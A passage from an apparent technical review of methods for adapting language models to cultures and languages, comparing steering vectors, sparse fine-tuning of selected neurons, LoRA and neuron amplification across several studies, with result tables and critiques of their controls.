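| Questions | Unsteered | English vector | Local-language vector | Names vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6 | 68.5 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| Names | 60.7 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 90.9 |
| Food, traditions and laws | 55.7 | 62.4 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 78.6 |
| CulturalBench | 75.2 | 78.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 86.0 |

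Every vector helped on every set of questions, but the best vector for each set achieved only 30% to 65% of the improvement that came from stating the country. These figures are probably a little high, because Veselovsky and colleagues chose the best layer and strength for each culture from a range of settings and don't mention keeping separate questions for the final test. The best layers were between 21 and 27, close to those that patching had identified, and the best strength was usually 2, the highest they tried.

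The names vector is the most informative of the three because it came only from questions about what the user might be called, yet it worked about as well as the others on questions about food and customs. It must therefore carry something more general than a preference for certain names. The exception was questions about cities, where Veselovsky and colleagues write that the names vector did better, but their figures show it behind both other vectors.

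A vector built from English prompts also improved answers to questions in other languages. Subtracting the vector made answers more American.

A steering vector's effect depends heavily on the contrast between the prompts used to build it. In another test, Veselovsky and colleagues subtracted activations on English questions from activations on their translations, so that the vector captured a change of language rather than a stated country. At the settings that worked best for this vector, it produced an average gain of about 8 points, compared with about 16 for the stated-country vector at the same settings.

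### Moving towards a culture or away from America

Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these tests. For the four other countries, the wrong option is always American, so a vector that only steered the model away from American answers would score well for all of them.

A "universal" vector, made by averaging the vectors of every culture except the one being tested, raised scores on the two-option questions by 4.1 to 14.0 points. Each culture's own local-language vector raised them by 7.5 to 19.3. But for the United States, the universal vector worked best at a strength of −2, meaning that subtracting the other four cultures' average made the answers more American. One would expect this if those vectors shared a push away from America.

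They therefore repeated the test with five options, one from each culture, so random guessing would score 20%. The table again shows the percentage of answers that fitted the culture.

| Culture | Unsteered | Universal vector | Own vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8 | 53.7 | 71.9 | 86.3 |
| France | 23.3 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 86.0 |
| Russia | 28.6 | 56.5 | 54.2 | 91.4 |
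| Turkey | 28.5 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 84.1 |
| United States | 21.9 | 37.1 | 59.6 | 84.8 |

Scores above 50% for Bangladesh, Russia and Turkey suggest that these cultures' own vectors steer the model towards particular cultures. A vector that only ruled out American answers would leave four others to choose from, and would not favour Russian answers for Russian prompts or Turkish answers for Turkish ones. The French vector clearly failed, even though the model gave most of the right answers when the prompt stated the country.

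The universal vector also passed, and this time the best strength for the United States was positive. It contains nothing from the culture being tested, so it can't supply that culture's answers itself. It may strengthen the link between the language of the prompt and the culture the model assumes. Veselovsky and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They describe the universal vector's results as similar to those of the cultures' own vectors, but its average is noticeably worse, at 44% compared with 54%. Even if it worked perfectly, it would mislead the French speaker in Montreal, because it relies on the language of the prompt.

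### Diversity and stereotypes in longer texts

Stating the country gives the most accurate answers, but it also makes longer texts more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B write 30 texts for each of 24 tasks in each of the five languages. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent each text's meaning as a vector. They also showed pairs of texts to GPT-4o and asked which was more stereotypical and which was more faithful to the culture. The table gives averages over the five languages.

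| Measure | Unsteered | Country stated | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between texts | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Stereotype score | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Steering kept most of the variety of the unsteered texts. Compared with stating the country, it scored lower on stereotyping in every language except French and higher on faithfulness in every language except Turkish. Several of these differences are small compared with their margins of error. In Bengali, the stereotype scores were 0.114 for steering and 0.125 for stating the country, each with a margin of more than 0.06.

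The low stereotype score of the unsteered texts doesn't necessarily mean that the model handles culture well. Many of the tasks, such as explaining photosynthesis or writing a dragon's diary, don't call for any cultural content, so the texts could avoid stereotypes simply by not mentioning any culture.

The sample texts show that some vectors steered the model towards the wrong culture, which the scores do not show. Asked in English to describe a traditional dance, the model steered towards Turkey chose the dabke, which it correctly placed in the Levant. Asked for a local dish, it gave a Syrian dip. The vector for Bangladesh produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India, and the one for Russia produced a soup that the model itself called Ukrainian. The French vector correctly produced the cancan and cassoulet, and the American one correctly produced square dancing and clam chowder.

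These are only a few examples, but they suggest that some of the vectors steer the model towards a region rather than a single country. Neither multiple-choice test would detect this, because a push towards the Middle East is enough to make the model pick the Turkish option when the alternatives come from America, France, Russia and Bangladesh. Having people from each culture judge the answers would be a better test, and Veselovsky and colleagues recommend doing so.

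### Why values are harder to steer

A society's values vary along several dimensions, whereas a default country is close to a single choice. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) studied two dimensions from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries according to their residents' answers to the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise security, to self-expression values.

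Models often answer survey questions with a refusal or a neutral number, so Dang and colleagues turned ten survey topics into 600 dilemmas with two options. For example, they replaced a question about how important religion is with a choice about whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They measured the model's position by the probability it gives to one option compared with the other.

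Sixty-five people in Vietnam answered both the survey and the dilemmas, as a check that the two measure the same attitudes. Their survey answers were significantly correlated with their choices in the dilemmas for six of the ten topics. The correlation for trust, one of the six, was negative, so the trust dilemmas may not measure the same attitude as the survey.

Dang and colleagues derived the vectors from half of the dilemmas, using pairs of prompts that gave the same situation followed by one option or the other. No prompt mentioned a country. Each vector is a direction for an axis of values, and the steering strength determines how far the model moves along it. They added the vectors at four layers in each of three small models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and tried to match Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

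They found that moving a model along one axis also moved it along the other. They measure this with an entanglement ratio:

$$E = \frac{|\text{shift on the other axis}|}{|\text{shift on the intended axis}|}$$

A perfectly selective vector would have a ratio of 0. The table shows the ratios for the vector alone, followed by the model's average distance from the four countries' real positions on the map.

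| Model | Entanglement ratio, vector alone | Distance, unchanged model | Distance, detailed prompt | Distance, prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 3.11 | 2.70 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 2.15 | 2.04 | 1.59 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.77 | 3.19 | 1.99 | 1.41 |

Dang and colleagues point out that the two axes are also correlated among people, at 0.47 across countries. That can explain some of the entanglement but probably not all of it. If the axes have a similar spread, a country one unit further along the first axis is on average about half a unit further along the second. In the models, the shift along the second axis was about three-quarters of the shift along the first.

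A vector would also need to reproduce how individual countries differ from the overall trend. When Dang and colleagues steered Gemma towards Denmark with a detailed prompt and a vector, the model moved closer to Denmark on the traditional–secular axis but further away on the other.

The same vector can have opposite effects in different settings. In Qwen, a vector for the survival–self-expression axis moved answers about the workplace towards self-expression and answers about legal matters towards survival. The two effects almost cancelled out in the average.

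The distances in the table make the prompt and vector together look much better than the prompt alone, especially in Qwen, but the comparison isn't quite even. Dang and colleagues chose the steering strength for each country that brought the model closest to that country's known position, although they used separate dilemmas for the final test. The prompt described the country's typical survey answers but had no comparable setting to adjust. Even so, the prompt alone brought Gemma closer to Denmark's and Vietnam's positions than the combination did. Steering also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by a few points.

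*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a translated version of the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare. The dilemmas test six preferences: for humans over animals, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, high-status people over low-status people, and larger groups over smaller ones. The misalignment score is the distance between a model's six preferences and those of people in a given country.

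Dao-Sy and colleagues used steering as one of their baselines. For each of 20 countries, they wrote prompts such as "Answer as someone from [country]", with values typical of that country, and contrasted them with prompts for the opposite values. They added the resulting vector at layer 32 of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average misalignment, where lower is better.

| Method | Misalignment |
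|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.454 |
| Prompt describing the country's values | 0.452 |
| Fixed adjustment to the scores of the two options | 0.439 |
| Steering vector for the country | 0.430 |
| Average over prompts for six different people | 0.364 |
| Dao-Sy and colleagues' own method | 0.346 |

The vector reduced misalignment by 5%, only slightly more than adding a fixed number to the options' scores. Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest that one fixed direction is a poor match for six preferences. At low strengths, a vector changes all six in nearly fixed proportions. If it increases the preference for sparing the young twice as much as the preference for sparing women, adjusting its strength won't change one without the other. A country's vector could have the right proportions by chance, but the contrasting prompts don't ensure this.

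Their own method doesn't change the model's activations. It has the model answer the same question on behalf of a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and of a typical adult from the country, and combines the scores. It also draws on the model's earlier answers for that country, so the adjustment can vary from one dilemma to the next.

Dao-Sy and colleagues didn't search for the best way to build or apply the steering vector, and they acknowledge that a stronger version might do better, so the comparison is not a fair test of steering. Lower misalignment also doesn't prove that a model has adapted to a particular country. When the researchers gave their method the wrong country's profile, misalignment rose by only 0.001 to 0.003 in one model and by about 0.02 in another. Less extreme answers also score better on this measure, so a method can improve its score just by making the model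 less decisive.

### Questions that already name the country

The weakest results come from a test of knowledge. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues entered a competition based on an extended version of BLEnD (*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, 2026). They made a steering vector for each language by subtracting the average activation on sentences in other languages from the average on 1,000 sentences in that language. They hoped that steering a model towards Persian, for example, would make its knowledge of Iran easier to access.

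The tests covered six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, at many layers and several steering strengths. The largest gain for any single language and region was 1.5 points, and some combinations lowered accuracy. Averaged over layers, the change was below 0.5 points. The best layer depended on the task and the prompt. In Qwen2.5 72B, it was layer 2 or 3 for multiple-choice questions and layer 7 or 8 for short written answers, whereas the competition entry had used layer 26.

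As a control, Al Ghussin and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 72-billion-parameter model with random vectors of the same length, and the effects stayed close to zero. The language vectors had somewhat larger effects, including some clear losses. Steering with them therefore had a specific effect, but it didn't reliably help.

One reason may be that the vectors come from contrasts between languages, not countries. Spain, Mexico and Ecuador shared one Spanish vector, and Britain, Australia and the United States shared one English vector. When the collection of sentences lacked a suitable variety, the substitute was sometimes a different language, such as Malay for questions in Chinese about Singapore and Sinhala for questions in Tamil about Sri Lanka. Veselovsky and colleagues also found that contrasting languages gave a weaker vector than contrasting text that states the country with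 text that doesn't, though their language-based vector still helped.

The questions probably matter more. As in the original BLEnD, they name the country, so there is no default country to correct. One asks, for example, which sport men most like to watch in Ireland. The remaining errors occur because the model lacks the information or fails to retrieve it even when the country is named.

A single steering vector can't supply facts the model lacks, because the same vector would have to provide the favourite sport for one question and a snack for preschool children for the next. Veselovsky and colleagues' questions suit steering better, since Gemma answered 79 to 100% of them correctly once the prompt stated the country. The vector mainly had to replace a missing sentence about where the user lived.

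This explanation fits the results, but the two studies also differ in their models, vectors and questions. A direct test would be to ask the BLEnD questions with and without the country's name, steering the same model with the same country vector in both cases. If the explanation is right, the vector should help much more when the name is missing.

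## Training only a small subset of weights

Unlike a steering vector, further training can give a model facts it lacks, but training every weight risks damaging the model's other abilities. Sparse fine-tuning freezes most of the weights to reduce that risk.

The best evidence is about languages, not cultures. Training the neurons linked to a language improved how three open models handled that language, and did less general damage than training random neurons. In two of the models, though, training random neurons improved the language almost as much. No published study appears to have trained the neurons linked to a culture directly and tested whether the model's cultural answers improve.

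### The masked update

Training measures how badly a model predicts a set of examples (the loss) and computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased. It then moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. Sparse fine-tuning first multiplies the gradient by a mask:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\mu \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L})$$

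Here $\theta$ is the list of all the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The mask $\mu$ has a 1 for each weight to train and a 0 for each frozen one, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Suppose a model had only three weights, 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10, with gradients of 2, −1 and 4. An ordinary step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes them to 0.48, −0.19 and 0.06. With the mask (1, 0, 0), the same step changes only the first weight, to 0.48.

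Freezing weights saves memory because Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight it trains. In *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025) calculate that training a whole 7-billion-parameter model takes 56 gigabytes, while training 1% of its weights takes 14.8.

Sparse fine-tuning produces a list of differences from the original weights, $\phi = \theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{original}}$, which is zero for every frozen weight. A developer can store this list separately, subtract it to restore the original model, or add several lists together. In *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Ansell, Ponti and colleagues (2021) trained one list on plain text in a language and another on English examples of a task. Adding both lists to the original weights produced a model that could do the task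 in that language, though it had seen examples of the task only in English.

Two lists can interfere if they change the same weights. When Ansell and colleagues varied the share of weights that each list could change, performance dropped markedly above about 30%. They suspect interference but say that overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) could also explain the drop. If developers made one list per culture, interference might be most common between related cultures, such as those of Spain and Mexico, because models seem to use some of the same neurons for both.

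### Choosing the mask

Ansell and colleagues train the whole model, find the weights with the largest absolute change, reset the model to its original values, and then train only the weights they found. They call this lottery ticket sparse fine-tuning, after the hypothesis that a large network contains a small "winning" subnetwork that could match the full network's performance if trained alone. The method takes a lot of compute because it needs a full round of ordinary training first.

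A large change doesn't guarantee that a weight is worth training. When Ansell and colleagues didn't restrict which weights could be selected, most of the selected weights were in the embedding matrix, which links tokens to vectors, and the resulting models performed worse. The researchers therefore froze the part of this matrix that produces the output.

A simpler option is to train only the constants called biases. *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) did this with BERT, while also training the small classification layer that each task needs. Biases make up 0.09% of the parameters in the smaller version of BERT. Training them gave an average score of 82.4 on GLUE, a set of English language tasks, compared with 82.3 for training the whole model. Training random subsets of the same size gave 78.5 for scattered weights and 79.5 for whole rows and columns.

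Training only the biases worked much worse when the model had to learn a new language. When Ansell and colleagues tested models on labelling parts of speech, average accuracy across languages was 71.1% for training the weights that changed most, 69.2% for random weights and 58.1% for biases. They suggest that there are too few biases to store what a new language requires.

Ben-Zaken and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities a model already has. This fits both results, and would explain why training a few bias terms is enough for English tasks. A small change might also be enough for the pumpkin question, since GPT-4o already knew the Japanese answer. Most Llama-style models have no bias terms, so a developer would have to add them first, and they would work like a steering vector.

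Other methods choose weights by the size of their gradients. ChildTuning, which Ansell and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, uses Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions depend on a weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ for input $x$. Squaring the gradient means that a weight counts as important whether increasing it makes the output more or less likely.

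A developer can also use a selection score such as LAPE or CULNIG to choose neurons, then unfreeze all of their weights. Training and the ablation experiments can then use the same list of neurons.

### How LoRA differs

LoRA also trains few parameters, but it doesn't leave most of the model's weights unchanged. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns an update to it as the product of two thin matrices:

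$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r$, called the rank, is small. In Llama 3.1 8B, an up projection has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 58.7 million weights. With a rank of 8, LoRA trains 8 × (14,336 + 4,096) = 147,456 numbers, about 0.25% as many. But the product $BA$ has about 58.7 million entries, usually all nonzero, so the update changes every neuron in the layer.

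Like LoRA, training only a few neurons produces a low-rank update, because an update that changes only 80 columns of a matrix has a rank of at most 80. But LoRA can spread its changes over all neurons, while a neuron mask confines them to a chosen set.

The low rank itself may not be essential. Rios and colleagues compared the original Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B with their developers' instruction-tuned versions and found that the changes to the MLP matrices had full rank. They conclude that the number of parameters trained matters more than the structure of the update.

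### Training the neurons of 12 languages

*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of training selected neurons. The test covered Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Aya Expanse 8B in 12 languages: Afrikaans, Estonian, Georgian, Icelandic, Latvian, Lithuanian, Macedonian, Maltese, Nepali, Slovak, Slovenian and Welsh.

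For each language, Gurgurov and colleagues used LAPE to select neurons that fired often in that language and in few of the other 11. Most of these neurons were in the upper layers, and related languages such as Slovak and Slovenian shared some of them. The researchers then trained only the selected neurons to predict the next token in up to 100 million tokens of web text in that language, keeping the attention blocks and all other neurons frozen.

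In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron has two rows and one column of 4,096 weights each, or 12,288 weights in total. The 2,581 neurons for Afrikaans therefore have about 31.7 million weights, or 0.39% of the model. The smallest set in Llama was for Georgian, with 1,150 neurons and 14.1 million weights, and the largest was for Welsh, with 6,020 neurons and 74.0 million weights. Across the three models, the share of weights trained was between about 0.2% and 1%.

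The tests in each language covered translation to and from English, topic classification and, except for Welsh, reading comprehension. Gurgurov and colleagues also gave the models six English tests of knowledge and reasoning to check for loss of general ability. The table shows the average results for Llama. The target-language average combines accuracies with translation scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation, so it is useful only for comparing methods.

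| Method | Share of weights trained | Target-language average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.6 | 63.1 |
| All weights | 100% | 11.9 | 25.5 |
| All MLP weights | 70% | 21.8 | 38.6 |
| LoRA on the MLP blocks | 0.7% | 28.4 | 56.1 |
| IA³ | 0.006% | 30.1 | 63.2 |
| Random neurons | 0.2–1% | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| Language neurons | 0.2–1% | 33.0 | 63.0 |

IA³ learns only numbers that scale existing activations up or down. It didn't harm the model's general performance, but it hardly improved performance in the target languages. For LoRA and IA³, the percentage is the number of trained parameters relative to the size of the model. LoRA trained 57 million parameters, compared with an average of about 38 million for the language neurons, so a lack of capacity can't explain its lower score.

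Training all weights gave surprisingly bad results, which Gurgurov and colleagues attribute to overfitting and catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. They also report that training all weights sometimes led to better predictions of text in the target language than training only the language neurons. A model could therefore get better at predicting Georgian text while getting worse at answering questions about it.

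Some scores were far below chance, which suggests that the models had stopped giving answers in the required form. After training on Georgian, the fully trained model got 0% on multiple-choice reading comprehension. After training on Welsh, it got 4% on an English test with two options per question, where a model that had only forgotten the facts should still get about half right.

A developer could probably avoid much of this damage by mixing instructions or general text into the training data, or by trying several learning rates. The comparison therefore shows that training the language neurons worked better than these particular versions of full training and LoRA. Gurgurov and colleagues didn't run either baseline on the other two models because they had limited computing resources.

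### Learning and protection

Random neurons are a better comparison because the amount and method of training were the same. In Llama, training them produced translations almost as good as training the language neurons did. On one of the two tests, the score for translation into the target language rose from 11.6 to 15.8 with random neurons and to 16.6 with language neurons.

The difference was much larger for reading comprehension and topic classification. Training random neurons lowered the reading score from 66.5% to 59.8% and the topic score from 40.9% to 34.1%. Training language neurons left the reading score almost unchanged, at 66.8%, and raised the topic score to 44.9%. Much of the benefit of selecting neurons therefore came from protecting abilities the model already had.

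The other two models make this clearer. The table gives averages over the per-language results that Gurgurov and colleagues report.

| Model | Target language: before | Target language: random neurons | Target language: language neurons | General: before | General: random neurons | General: language neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6 | 29.9 | 33.0 | 63.1 | 58.8 | 63.0 |
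| Mistral Nemo 12B | 26.2 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 67.8 | 59.6 | 64.5 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 25.7 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 |

In Mistral, training random neurons worked better than training language neurons in seven of the 12 languages. Language neurons had the higher average only because of Icelandic, where random neurons scored almost 10 points lower. In Aya, random neurons achieved more than 90% of the improvement.

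Training the language neurons did less damage to general abilities in all three models, but only Llama kept them almost intact. Mistral lost 3.3 points and Aya 1.4. One of the six general tests couldn't reveal much damage in Llama, because each question has two options and the model scored only 51% before training.

Selecting neurons this way may protect English performance, because a neuron that is active on Maltese but almost inactive on English can change a lot without affecting English answers. But the selection method compared the 12 target languages only with one another, not with English, so a neuron that fired on both Maltese and English could still count as specific to Maltese.

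The neurons' positions in the model could also explain some of the difference. Gurgurov and colleagues spread the random neurons evenly over all layers, whereas the language neurons were mostly in the upper ones. Training neurons in early or middle layers might do more damage, regardless of what those neurons respond to. Choosing random neurons from the same layers as the language neurons would separate the two explanations.

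### Languages that got worse

Training the language neurons raised Aya's scores in every language, by between 2.1 points for Slovak and 21.5 for Maltese. Scores fell by 1.1 points for Georgian in Llama, and by 0.2 for Latvian, 1.8 for Nepali and 2.4 for Slovenian in Mistral. Gains tended to be larger for languages with less text online, probably because the models had learned less about them.

Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the sets of neurons for some languages were too small. That is plausible for Georgian in Llama, which had the smallest set. But no other method improved it either, including training all the weights, so the problem may be the training text or the model itself. The explanation fits Nepali in Mistral even less well, because Nepali had 5,567 neurons, the third-largest set in that model.

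Gurgurov and colleagues trained Llama on different amounts of text, from 50 to 200 million tokens, in seven of the languages. Performance improved with more text in five of them but fell in Lithuanian and Maltese.

### Which weights changed most

Training changed the output columns in the down projection most. In Llama's later layers, these columns changed three to five times as much as the gate and up rows. Gurgurov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training mostly preserved how the model detects features and changed the outputs they trigger.

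In a further experiment, the size of a change was a poor guide to its importance. Gurgurov and colleagues trained only some parts of each selected neuron in six of the languages. The average score rose from 31.9 before training to 34.4 when they trained only the output columns, 34.6 when they trained only the up rows, and 36.2 when they trained all three parts. The rows therefore contributed as much as the columns, even though they changed much less.

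Only changes to the rows could make a neuron respond differently to a French speaker in Paris and one in Montreal.

### When selected neurons gave no advantage

An earlier study found no benefit from training language neurons. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used 100,000 English examples and tested the models in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. To restrict the training to language neurons, they combined LoRA with a mask, so that the update became

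$$\Delta W = M \odot (BA)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 only for the weights of the selected neurons. In Llama, accuracy in Vietnamese was 80.1% after training the Vietnamese neurons, compared with 80.5% for the baseline, which had also learned the task from English examples. The corresponding figures were 74.9% and 75.0% in Hindi, and 69.8% and 70.0% in Urdu. Training random neurons gave similar results.

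Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers and the classification layer, and they suggest that training the attention layers was already enough for the task. If so, any contribution from the neurons would have been hard to see.

The training data probably matter more to the different outcomes than the choice of languages and the use of LoRA, which are the reasons Gurgurov and colleagues give. Mondal and colleagues tried to transfer a skill from English to Hindi, so their training data contained no Hindi. English text produces very little gradient for the output column of a neuron that fires almost only on Hindi, and it contains no new information about Hindi anyway. Gurgurov and colleagues trained on text in the target language. The two results are compatible because neurons can be a good place to store new material about a language without being a good way to transfer other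 skills into it.

Other experiments suggest that nearly any subset of weights is enough for an easy task. Rios and colleagues trained randomly chosen individual weights in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In Mistral 7B, training 0.05% of the weights gave 97.3% accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. LoRA scored 97.1% with about as many parameters, and full training scored 97.4%. Training only the final classification layer gave 94.9%, so the model already had most of the necessary ability.

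Training random weights and LoRA also gave similar results overall on English classification tasks from GLUE, with each ahead on some. In BERT, training random subsets had worked noticeably worse on such tasks than training biases, but 0.09% of BERT is only about 100,000 weights, whereas 0.05% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 3.5 million. Choosing the best weights may matter less when that many are trained.

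Experiments that train culture neurons therefore need a control that trains random neurons. A rise in cultural accuracy after training would show that the model had learned from the data, but it would be little evidence that the choice of neurons mattered unless training an equally large random set led to less learning or more damage.

### Ordinary training on cultural data

Even when any weight can change, training on cultural data has mixed results. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) reports that further training on culture-rich data had effects ranging from a 0.2-point gain to a 5.0-point loss in accuracy on several multilingual benchmarks. Using a mask to limit which weights changed might have prevented some of the losses, but it couldn't have made the data more useful.

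*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that cultural fine-tuning brought models closer to human values, as measured by alignment scores, but sharply reduced the variety of their behaviour. The paper compares the neurons active before and after training and concludes that the fine-tuned models relied on a restricted part of their activation space. Training only a few neurons might preserve more of the original variety by leaving the rest of the model unchanged, but it might also reduce variety further by pushing answers about many cultures through the same few neurons.

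When Gurgurov and colleagues trained the language neurons in Llama, the model's representations of sentences in the target language became more similar to those of the same sentences in other languages. The average similarity was 90.5 out of 100, compared with 87.7 after training random neurons. That probably helps with translation, but it might also make it harder for the model to infer which country a user means, because models use the language of a prompt as a cue. Gurgurov and colleagues didn't test cultural questions.

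### Where training damages cultural knowledge

The closest experiment on culture tested which parts of a model a developer should avoid training. Yamamoto and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on two general language tasks, judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each time, they trained about 10% of the model's parameters.

They chose those parameters in two ways. One set consisted of the seven MLP blocks with the most culture-general neurons, in layer 7 and layers 9 to 14 of 48. These blocks contain 3,880 such neurons, or 48% of the total. The other set consisted of blocks with no culture-general neurons. These were mostly attention blocks, many in deep layers, along with two MLP blocks near the end of the model.

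Scores on the general tasks rose whichever set of blocks Yamamoto and colleagues trained. Scores on BLEnD and CulturalBench fell when they trained the culture-rich blocks and barely changed when they trained the others. This suggests that developers who want to teach a model an unrelated task without harming its cultural knowledge should avoid training the culture-rich blocks.

The effect depended on the learning rate. At a third of the original rate, training either set of blocks had little effect on cultural scores. At a rate two-thirds higher than the original, training the culture-rich blocks lowered the scores early on, and training the other blocks lowered them later. A developer could therefore protect cultural knowledge by using a lower learning rate, although freezing the culture-rich blocks seems to allow faster training.

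The experiment can't show that the culture-general neurons caused the difference. Each MLP block in Gemma 3 12B has 15,360 neurons. The block with the most culture-general neurons has 785, or about 5%, and across all seven blocks they make up only 3.6%. The two sets also differ in depth and in type, since one is all MLP blocks and the other is mostly attention. Training middle MLP blocks might damage many kinds of factual knowledge, not just cultural knowledge.

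Training the same seven blocks with the culture-general neurons frozen would show whether those neurons matter. Testing the models on an unrelated subject, such as chemistry, would show whether the damage is specific to culture.

### Training culture neurons directly

Yamamoto and colleagues suggest two ways future work could use the neurons they identified to improve cultural answers. To correct cultural knowledge, a developer could edit the blocks with the most culture-general neurons. To add new knowledge, a developer could freeze the culture neurons and train the other neurons in those blocks, in the hope of placing new facts near the old ones without overwriting them.

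Ablation results don't show which approach is better. If switching off a neuron lowers accuracy on questions about Iran, the neuron already helps the model answer them, and training could strengthen or destroy that contribution. In the language experiments, training the selected neurons usually helped, but those neurons were mostly in upper layers, near the model's output. CULNIG's neurons are mostly in shallow to middle layers, so the same training might affect them differently.

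There are also fewer of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, CULNIG selects 549 neurons for Iran and 345 for the United Kingdom. Even if all the neurons for Iran were MLP neurons, they would have about 6.7 million weights, less than half the number in the Georgian set, which Gurgurov and colleagues suspected was too small. That many weights might be enough to correct some facts or shift a default, but perhaps not to learn a large body of new material.

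A direct test could train the Iranian neurons on English text about Iran, so that the model wouldn't simply improve at Persian. It would need an equally large random set of neurons from the same layers as a control, questions about other countries to measure spillover, and questions that don't specify a country to check whether the model's default had changed as well as its knowledge.

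## Turning individual neurons and features up as well as off

A developer can also turn a neuron up without training it, by raising its activation while the model runs. Ablation shows that a behaviour depends on certain neurons, and turning them up tests whether they can produce it. The culture studies described earlier only switched neurons off. The best evidence on turning up individual neurons again comes from languages, where it is easy to check whether the model answers in the intended language, such as Korean.

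### Turning up language neurons

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, used LAPE to select neurons for 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in each language and tried to make it answer in a different one, without mentioning that language in the prompt. To turn a neuron up, they added its average activation on text in the target language, $b_i$, to whatever value it already had:

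$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + b_i$$

In some runs, they also switched off the neurons for the language of the question. A separate program then identified the language of each answer. The table shows the percentage of answers in the intended language for the largest sets of neurons they tried.

| Change to the target language's neurons | Target neurons turned up | Question language's neurons also off |
|---|---|---|
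| Add the average activation | 43.3 | 55.4 |
| Add the difference from the average for other languages | 37.5 | 51.2 |
| Replace the activation with the average | 32.8 | 42.8 |

Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that adding works better than replacing because it keeps the information the neuron was already carrying. Languages with a lot of text online, such as Chinese and German, were easier to produce than others. The method in the second row uses a difference of means, as many steering vectors do, but it apparently changed only the selected neurons, because its success rate depended on how many were selected. The comparison therefore can't show whether changing selected neurons works better than applying a steering vector to a whole layer.

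Switching neurons off doesn't determine what replaces the lost behaviour. When Gurgurov and colleagues switched off the English neurons and asked 70 questions in English, the model answered a few of them in Spanish, French or Russian. When they also switched off the French neurons, the answers that changed language were mostly in Russian. Some answers stayed in English throughout. Removing a default country could similarly move the model to its next most likely country rather than the user's.

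*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher success rate, above 90% on average, in three models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. But its measure is more lenient. It counts the intervention as a success if the probability of the right answer in the target language rises by any amount relative to that of the same answer in the original language. Suppose a model gives the Indonesian "Irlandia" a probability of 0.6 and the English "Ireland" a probability of 0.001. If turning up the English neurons raises the probability of "Ireland" to 0.002, that counts as a success, although the model would still answer in Indonesian.

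Setting the English neurons to zero also counted as a shift from Indonesian to English in 84 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This may be because the neurons' gate outputs are slightly negative on most Indonesian text, so zeroing would raise them. Setting them to the tenth percentile of their values, which is probably negative, shifted only 5 to 34% of answers towards English. Zero is therefore not always the right value for switching a neuron off, and Gurgurov and colleagues sometimes used a small negative number instead.

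Rahmanisa and colleagues also measured accuracy in six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They fixed each selected neuron at its highest average activation over any sentence in its language. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy across the six models, in percentage points. "Other languages" covers cases such as answering Thai questions with the Italian neurons turned up.

| Test | Same language | Other languages |
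|---|---|---|
| Regional knowledge (Include-lite) | +0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +0.5 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (XWinograd) | −0.8 to +1.3 | −7.2 to −3.4 |
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | −0.4 to +0.1 | −6.0 to −1.4 |

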